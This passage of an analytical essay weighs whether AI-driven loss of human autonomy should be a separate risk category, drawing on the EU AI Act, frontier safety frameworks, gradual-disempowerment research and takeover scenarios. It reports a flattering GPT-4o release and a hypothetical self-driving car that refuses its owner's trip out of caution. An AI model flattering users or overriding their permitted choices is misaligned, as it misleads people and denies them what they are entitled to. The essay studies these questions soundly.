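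The slow change in Ruth's values would also be very hard to bring under the ban, because the app did her no obvious physical, psychological or financial harm. Under Article 5, losing the ability to make informed decisions counts only when it leads to some further harm.

There is a reasonable case for this omission. Without a harm threshold, regulators would have to decide which of Ruth's values were truly hers, and nobody has found a neutral way to do that. They might also prosecute ordinary advertisers, even though the Act's introductory text says that lawful advertising practices are not manipulative in themselves. A ban with such heavy fines should probably be narrow. Ruth may get more help from the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires the largest platforms to offer at least one version of their recommendations that isn't based on profiling. She can then turn off the tailoring without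 anyone having to prove that it harmed her.

### Company thresholds for manipulation

Some AI companies also have their own rules for when a model is too dangerous to release without extra protection. In 2025, two of them changed their rules on manipulation in opposite ways.

Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. The framework sets "critical capability levels", at which a model could contribute to severe harm unless the company takes extra precautions. A model reaches the new level if someone could misuse it to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in high-stakes situations, and this could reasonably be expected to cause severe harm. The company said the addition put into practice its earlier research on how generative AI manipulates people.

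OpenAI tracked persuasion as a risk from the first version of its Preparedness Framework in 2023, but stopped in April 2025. To be tracked under the new version, a risk must be plausible, measurable, severe and new, and its harm must be either immediate or impossible to remedy. Severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI said it would instead address persuasion through measures such as its rules for how models should behave, restrictions on political campaigning, and investigations into people who use its products for influence operations.

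OpenAI's decision is easier to defend for a single persuasive conversation than for lasting influence. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the effect of one conversation about policy mostly faded within ten months, so most of the harm would be neither immediate nor permanent. But nobody has tested the effect of talking to the same assistant every day for years. If those conversations changed a person's values, the change could be very hard to reverse, because she might no longer want to. The change would also be difficult to measure, and the risk could fail OpenAI's test for that reason alone.

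DeepMind's threshold at least requires the company to look for dangerous manipulative abilities. But the framework classifies manipulation as a form of misuse, so it suits a model that could help a government deceive voters but barely covers an assistant that learns to flatter millions of users without being asked.

The flattering version of GPT-4o would probably have passed under either framework, because its harm was spread thinly over many conversations. OpenAI finished releasing it ten days after publishing its new rules. The company later promised to treat problems such as deception and a model's personality as possible reasons to block a launch. For someone like Ruth, this routine check is likely to matter more than a threshold for catastrophes, because it can catch a small harmful influence before the company releases the model to everyone.

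## Arguments for and against a separate category of risk

Companies and governments tend to organise their work on AI risks by category. Once a risk has its own category, someone usually has the job of testing for it, and researchers can apply for money to study it. The loss of autonomy is mostly grouped with fraud, disinformation and misalignment. There are four main arguments for giving it its own category, and five against.

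### Harm without a villain or a fault

The simplest argument for a separate category goes like this:

1. Misuse involves someone who means harm, while malfunction and misalignment involve a system that doesn't do what its developer or user intended.
2. AI can reduce people's autonomy when nobody means harm and every system does what it should.
3. So those categories leave out some losses of autonomy.

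In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the company behind Claude, considers a future in which AI never attacks people and no government uses it to oppress them. He thinks a lot could still go wrong through "normal business incentives and nominally consensual transactions". For example, most people might become addicted to talking to AI. Or an AI might watch everything a person does and tell her what to do and say at each moment, so that she has a good life but no freedom or pride in what she achieves.

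*Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity* (Kahn, 2026) recommends the essay more for its remedies than its warnings. Amodei mentions these risks only briefly, as examples of "unknown unknowns", and doesn't estimate how likely they are. *The Adolescence is Already Here*, a reply to the essay, argues that some of the effects are already visible as subtle changes in how people think, decide and relate to each other, but that people miss them because the tools feel helpful. That may be right, but people could also easily imagine such subtle effects where none exist.

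Krook (2025), in *When Autonomy Breaks*, thinks people could lose their autonomy even to an AI that acts in humanity's best interests. He imagines a self-driving car, programmed to do everything it can to prevent harm, that refuses to take its owner to her best friend's birthday party on a rainy night. Nobody has hacked the car, and staying at home is probably safer. But it's doubtful that the car is fully aligned with its owner, who cares about her friend as well as her safety. An AI that gave weight to everything she values might well drive her there slowly.

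Omar's companion app and Paul's implant are better examples, and they show that people can lose autonomy without malice or a fault. This doesn't yet justify a new category, because many classification schemes already include structural or systemic risk for harms of this kind. Paul's case fits badly in that category, but one case is a weak reason to change a whole scheme.

### Damage to the judgement that would notice it

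When a product harms people, they usually notice the harm and dislike it. They can then complain, sue, switch to a rival or vote for stricter laws. These responses all depend on their own judgement. If an AI system changes what a person values, or leaves her less able to think a decision through, she may not object even when she has good reason to. The loss of autonomy would then need its own monitoring, because the checks that expose other harms can miss it.

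Suppose a video app changes the values of 1,000 people, and 10% of them come to resent it. The company might receive 100 complaints. An update then makes the change so smooth that only 1% resent it. Complaints fall to 10, and the company's records show a great improvement, although the app still changes the values of 1,000 people.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar difficulty for whole societies. Culture shapes what people want, so their liking it isn't independent evidence that it is good for them. The paper also notes that researchers often lack an outside reference point for measuring how well a society serves its members.

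Other people can provide some of the missing judgement. Families noticed harmful behaviour in patients whose brain stimulation had made them hypomanic, and Ruth's friends asked why she had stopped volunteering. Researchers can also compare people who use an app with people who don't. These checks weaken as more people use the same system, because fewer unaffected people remain to notice changes.

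The argument that these harms conceal themselves applies mainly to lost authenticity. A doctor whose skills have declined still wants to find tumours, and she can see from her detection rate that she is missing some. Alcohol also impairs the judgement needed to resist it, since people are worse at deciding whether to have a fifth drink after they have had four. Governments deal with this through licensing laws and taxes, without a special theory of self-concealing harm. The argument is therefore a good reason to monitor more than complaints, but a weaker reason to create a separate category of risk.

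### Remedies that security and alignment don't supply

Some risks to autonomy would remain even if security and alignment work both succeeded completely. If nobody could hack Paul's implant and it did exactly what its maker wanted, the maker could still reduce the weight it gives Paul's signal without asking him. A hospital could still let its doctors go for years without unaided practice. Paul needs a rule about consent and the doctors need a training schedule, which neither security nor alignment work would normally provide.

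Kulveit and colleagues make the same point about society as a whole. They argue that aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions is not enough, because the economy and government could gradually stop serving people even if each system followed its instructions.

One could reply that alignment should mean more than following instructions. Amodei wants AI models to have their users' long-term interests at heart, in a way that thoughtful people would endorse. He thinks part of the remedy is to improve Claude's constitution, the document that sets out how Anthropic wants the model to behave. A companion app built on this principle might tell Omar to ring a friend and go to bed. That would help him a good deal, and designing the app to do so would count as alignment work.

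But the company would have to accept losing some of Omar's evenings to a rival with a less scrupulous app, which is a problem of competition. It would also have to decide whose endorsement counts. Thoughtful people would probably agree that Omar should see his friends, but they might disagree about whether Ruth's ambition to get rich is a loss or just a change. So the argument succeeds against narrow alignment, but broader alignment would solve part of the problem if companies had reason to pursue it.

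### How small losses could become permanent

The most ambitious argument for a separate category is that many small losses, such as letting an AI answer a few emails, could add up to an irreversible loss of human influence over society. Kulveit and colleagues call this gradual disempowerment.

Kulveit and colleagues begin by asking why economies, cultures and governments serve people at all. One reason is that people steer them deliberately, by voting, going on strike or refusing to buy things. The other is that these systems cannot run without people, which creates some incentive to keep people healthy, educated and cooperative. Kulveit and colleagues call this second reason implicit alignment, and think we underestimate it because we have never seen a society without it.

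Their argument can be put in five steps:

1. Economies, cultures and states depend on human work and thought, which gives people influence over them.
2. Firms and governments replace people with AI where it is cheaper or better, and those that refuse fall behind.
3. As these systems come to need people less, people lose influence over them.
4. A loss of influence in one system makes influence in the others harder to defend.
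5. Eventually, people have too little influence left to reverse the process.

In the United States, about 60% of national income goes to workers, and consumer spending is about 70% of GDP. Companies make what people want largely because people have wages to spend. If AI did most of the work, wages would shrink, and companies would have less reason to make things for people without much money.

Governments depend on people for taxes, and for soldiers and police officers who can refuse an order. Kulveit and colleagues compare a government funded by AI to a "rentier state", which is funded by income such as oil revenue and so has less need to listen to its citizens. Destructive ideologies have also historically needed living believers, and groups that followed them tended to fail. If AI systems could create and spread ideas by themselves, an ideology could survive much more damage to its believers.

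Protecting people in one of these areas can weaken them in another. Suppose AI replaces most workers, and the government taxes AI companies to pay everyone a comfortable income. Nobody is poor, but people now depend on the government's payments, and it no longer depends on their taxes. If it becomes less responsive to them, they have no wage taxes to withhold and little money of their own to spend on opposing it.

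In what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people could be richer than today but have less say over what happens, which might not feel like a disaster. Under absolute disempowerment, people might struggle to afford food or land because AI systems could outbid them. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this could plausibly lead to human extinction.

The argument depends heavily on whether people who lose their economic importance also lose their political influence. Amodei too worries that they could, because he thinks democracy rests on the economy needing the population as a whole, and that its implicit social contract may fail if that need disappears.

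There are counterexamples. Retired people do little paid work, but politicians court them because they vote. Norway has a lot of oil and is still a democracy. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that retired people live among workers who expect to retire, and that Norway was a democracy before it found oil and still taxes its citizens. Both answers are fair, but the second also suggests that strong institutions can survive a large change in where a government's money comes from.

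A large loss of autonomy can still be reversible. Suppose a town council hands 5% of its remaining decisions to software every year. After 14 years it makes fewer than half of them, and after 45 years about a tenth. No single year's change would seem worth a protest. The council could still vote to take every decision back. The loss becomes permanent only if the council has given up something it needs to do that, such as staff who know how to do the work. Kulveit and colleagues describe a mechanism that would make the loss permanent by eroding the influence people need to reverse it. They argue from incentives and historical comparisons, which show that the danger is credible but not how likely it is.

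### Everyday decisions, accumulated shocks and lost trust

Krook reaches a similar conclusion by starting with individuals. He makes four assumptions:

1. People have autonomy, and no reward could make up for losing it.
2. AI will surpass people at a wide range of tasks.
3. People will hand over more decisions until deciding for themselves would be illogical, because the results would be worse.
4. Institutions will come to favour AI's decisions and resist human ones.

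Krook compares the outcome to a conservatorship, in which a court lets a guardian run a person's life for that person's own good. The singer Britney Spears was under one for 13 years and continued to tour the world during that time.

A court imposed that arrangement on Spears, whereas Helen can ignore an assistant's advice about dinner. The argument therefore relies heavily on the assumption about institutions, which is most plausible for driving. Krook cites a study of insurance claims in which Waymo's self-driving cars had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers. If such results hold up, insurers might charge human drivers so much that few people could afford to drive.

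It is much harder to believe that deciding for oneself would become illogical in every part of life. Even if software could pick a more suitable husband for Helen, choosing him herself is part of what she values about being married. Krook's claim that nothing could make up for lost autonomy is too strong if it covers partial losses, because people who are ill and frightened reasonably tell a doctor to decide for them.

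Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, compares two routes to an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent decline in humanity's prospects. On the decisive route, the catastrophe comes abruptly, for example when a superintelligent AI takes over. On the accumulative route, smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse.

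Kasirzadeh explains the accumulative route using systems analysis, the study of how the parts of a complex system affect each other. A small disturbance grows as it spreads through the connections between the parts. If the system is already close to a threshold, the disturbance can tip it into a different state. Her examples include a trading error that sets off a chain of automated trades, and a failed power station that brings down others.

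In her main scenario, set in 2040, AI assistants manipulate people so effectively that sensible public debate is nearly impossible. Criminals take over household devices and use them to attack power grids, surveillance makes people afraid to speak freely, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Society might manage any one of these problems, but together they leave it too fragile to absorb another shock.

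Kasirzadeh's scenario is a thought experiment, not a forecast. It requires something to break down, whereas in the gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe, society could keep working while people lose control of it. Her scenario also gives little support to a separate category of risk. Much of its harm comes from ordinary misuse, and manipulation matters largely because it makes a society worse at dealing with its other problems.

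Behaviour modification could also damage social cohesion, which is roughly people's willingness to trust each other and treat each other's interests as partly their own. Suppose a news feed gets more clicks from topics that set neighbours against each other, and automated accounts fill the replies with abuse that seems to come from real people. Each reader may become only slightly angrier, but neighbours who no longer trust each other will find it hard to agree on anything, including how to regulate the feed.

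An assessment of each resident's autonomy could miss a loss of social cohesion, because this harm concerns relationships between people. The mechanism is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. In the recommender simulations, for instance, users became polarised because researchers had designed them to. Societies also lost cohesion for many other reasons long before news feeds existed.

### Whether existing categories already cover the cases

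The most direct objection to a separate category is that existing risk categories and regulation already cover the cases it would contain. Otto's phone scam is misuse. Ruth's flattering assistant is misaligned, at least if its maker wanted honest answers. Consumer-protection law could deal with Omar's companion app, and medical-device regulators could deal with Paul's update.

Jain (2024) gives a related reason for doubt in *The threat to human autonomy in AI systems is a design problem*, arguing that AI and autonomy aren't inherently in conflict and that the threats often come from poor design, such as a lack of transparency. Better design could preserve what Jain calls "meta-autonomy", people's ability to decide when to decide. For example, a judge who feels pressure to follow a computer's estimate of a defendant's risk has lost some of this ability, and a court could restore it by changing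 how and when she sees the estimate.

A problem that better design could fix can still deserve its own category. Better buildings, wiring and alarms could prevent most fire deaths, and we still have fire inspectors. Design also depends on incentives. If an app earns more when its users stay up late, its maker already knows how to design it differently and has chosen not to.

The better reply is that existing categories miss some losses of autonomy. Consumer protection works best when a customer can point to a loss, such as money or health, and Ruth can't point to one when her values slowly change. Consumer law wouldn't address gradual disempowerment either, because every customer might be satisfied with every purchase. This reply succeeds only in part, because existing categories do cover many of the cases people usually have in mind.

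### A harm without an agreed measure

Regulators can't enforce a limit on something they can't measure, and there is no agreed measure of autonomy. Suppose researchers score two assistants out of 100 for their effects on users' agency and authenticity. The first gets 80 for agency and 50 for authenticity, and the second gets 60 and 75. If both parts count equally, the second assistant scores higher overall, by 67.5 to 65. If agency counts for 60% of the total, the first scores higher, by 68 to 66. The ranking depends on a judgement about how much each part matters, which experiments can't settle.

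Defenders of a separate category can answer that other serious harms have the same problem. Doctors ask patients to rate their pain from 0 to 10, although nobody can check that one person's 7 means the same as another's. Regulators can also use separate indicators without adding them up, such as whether people perform worse after losing access to a tool, whether users can find and use the off switch, and whether a new preference lasts through a month without tailored recommendations.

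For society as a whole, Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of GDP, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems mostly make, and the proportion of popular content that people create. These are measurable in principle, but only rough guides to loss of control. A company whose directors let AI choose its suppliers hasn't necessarily lost control, since the directors may be glad to have time for more important decisions.

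The answer works for agency and competence, where testers can observe what people are able to do. It works less well for authenticity, because the indicators can give testers reason to suspect that Ruth's values aren't her own but can't establish it. A category could still include authenticity, as long as nobody set a pass mark for it.

### Past alarms about new media

Every medium changes what people want, and people have often overestimated the damage. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates tells a story in which a king warns that writing will make people forgetful. In 1957 the market researcher James Vicary claimed that messages flashed too briefly to notice had made cinema audiences buy more popcorn. The claim alarmed many people, but he later admitted he had too little data to support it. Perhaps worries about AI will also look exaggerated in fifty years.

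Some results weaken the case for treating these risks as a separate category. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants from their 2026 experiments again five to ten months after a single conversation about policy, and found that most of the AI's effect had gone. The evidence that doctors lose much skill by using AI is also weak.

Some earlier alarms were justified, however. Kulveit and colleagues mention the tobacco industry, which spent decades influencing government policy and public attitudes to smoking. They also argue that AI differs from earlier media. Printing presses and cameras helped people create and spread culture, but people still did most of the creating, choosing and discussing. AI could eventually take over all of these roles. An AI system could also detect that a reader is losing interest and change the story in response, which a printed novel can't do.

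A defender might add that we are poor judges of past media because we grew up with them. Someone raised on television may not see how it affected her attention or tastes. This is possible, but relying on it is dangerous because the same argument could be used to dismiss any evidence that a new technology is harmless. Past false alarms are a good reason to expect smaller effects than the most worried writers do, and to demand long-term evidence, but they don't show that AI's effects will be small or establish how to classify them.

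### Whether manipulation and merging belong together

Ruth's video app may change what she wants, while Paul's implant changes whether his arm does what he wants. Ruth's case calls for research on recommender systems and perhaps a different feed, but Paul's calls for engineers, doctors and a reliable stop button. Philosophers' use of the word "autonomy" for both cases seems a weak reason to give them to one team.

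One reply is that useful categories often contain very different things. Environmental harm, for example, includes oil spills and aircraft noise, which need different experts and equipment. Ruth's and Paul's cases are alike in that a company can adjust part of the process that leads from a person's values to their actions, and the person may not be able to tell.

One device could also combine both kinds of influence. To evaluate a brain stimulator that learned from a patient's mood ratings, researchers would need to understand both implants and systems that learn to change their users. The same would be true of an AI assistant that became part of Otto's memory and rewrote his notes.

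This reply is a fair reason for researchers to share ideas, but few products today combine the two problems. Adding gradual disempowerment makes the category even looser, because a hermit may govern himself well with no influence over the economy, and a population could lose most of its influence without manipulation changing anyone's values. The objection therefore mostly succeeds against a single category with a single set of rules.

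### Support for autonomy and the danger of paternalism

AI can also help people to govern themselves. An implant lets a man with ALS talk to his family, and a translation app lets a recent immigrant read her tenancy agreement without relying on her landlord's account of it. Jain points out that AI can help people to achieve more meaningful goals and make more authentic choices, but warns that it could reduce the variety of culture available to them. A category that counted only losses would make Paul's robotic arm look like a danger, even though he can't pick up a cup without it.

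Measures to protect autonomy can themselves reduce it. Suppose a government bans companion chatbots because some users become dependent on them. Omar might benefit, but a housebound widow who enjoys talking to one for an hour each evening would lose something she values, and she never asked for protection. The same problem arises if a regulator decides that Ruth's new values aren't really hers. Krook fears that AI will place humanity under a conservatorship, but a law that stopped adults from delegating their own decisions would somewhat resemble one too.

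Supporters of protection can reply that many safeguards give people more control. The option of an untailored feed, a way to export one's records and a requirement to ask users before changing their settings don't prevent anyone from doing what they want. Even John Stuart Mill, who strongly opposed paternalism, thought that a person should not be free to sell himself into slavery, because he would be using his freedom to give it up for good.

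The reply works for safeguards that leave the choice with the user, but it is weaker for outright bans, because very few uses of AI resemble selling oneself into slavery. Children are a different case, because they are still acquiring the competence that autonomy requires, and we already let adults make many decisions for them. For competent adults, protecting autonomy should normally mean making an influence easier to understand, refuse or reverse, while leaving them free to accept it.

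### Three ways to classify the risk

A scheme could recognise the loss of autonomy without giving it a separate category. It could treat it as a type of harm that many kinds of risk can cause, or as a factor that makes other risks worse. The table shows what each choice would change.

| How to treat the loss of autonomy | Testing | Law | Research priorities |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separate category | A dedicated team with its own tests and release threshold | A specific law or regulator | A dedicated budget, including long studies of users |
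| A type of harm that cuts across categories | Checks on users' judgement and control within existing tests | Existing laws count lost autonomy as harm | Shared measures for different fields |
| A factor that worsens other risks | Tests of whether reliance makes people miss other failures | Stricter duties where people must catch errors | Studies of how risks interact |

A separate category would make the risk harder to ignore. Few large companies publicly acknowledge the loss of human agency, and a required heading in risk reports would at least make the others consider it. But a dedicated team's work would often overlap with that of other teams. If a chatbot flattered its users into bad investments, the alignment team would want to fix its training, the fraud team might investigate the investments, and it would be unclear what remained for the autonomy team to do.

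If lost autonomy were treated as a type of harm, investigators would record the cause of each incident separately from its effect on the person. The cause might be misuse in Otto's case and competition in Omar's, but both records could list lost control over one's decisions as a harm. The alignment team would keep testing for flattery and would also check whether users make worse decisions after a month with the assistant.

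The EU could let regulators treat a serious loss of the ability to make informed decisions as significant harm in itself under the AI Act. It could limit this to losses of agency and competence, so that regulators would not have to decide which values are truly a person's own. The main drawback is that sharing responsibility for checking for a harm can easily lead to nobody doing it, so someone would still need to maintain the measures and make sure that teams use them.

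Treating lost autonomy as a factor that worsens other risks would direct attention to places where people are supposed to catch a machine's mistakes. Suppose hospital software makes 100 dangerous errors a year, and pharmacists catch 90 of them. If they come to trust the software and catch only 80, the errors that reach patients double from 10 to 20, although the software is no worse. A test of the software alone would miss this, so testers would have to study the pharmacists too. However, this approach would leave out Ruth's case, because her change of values doesn't have to make any other disaster more likely.

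These risks need not all be classified the same way. The harms to individuals like Ruth, Omar and Paul seem best treated as a type that cuts across categories, because they have different causes and mostly need different experts. The case for a separate category is stronger for gradual disempowerment. Its remedies would involve taxes, ownership, voting and limits on how much authority institutions hand to AI, which are mostly outside the work of a team that tests one model at a time.
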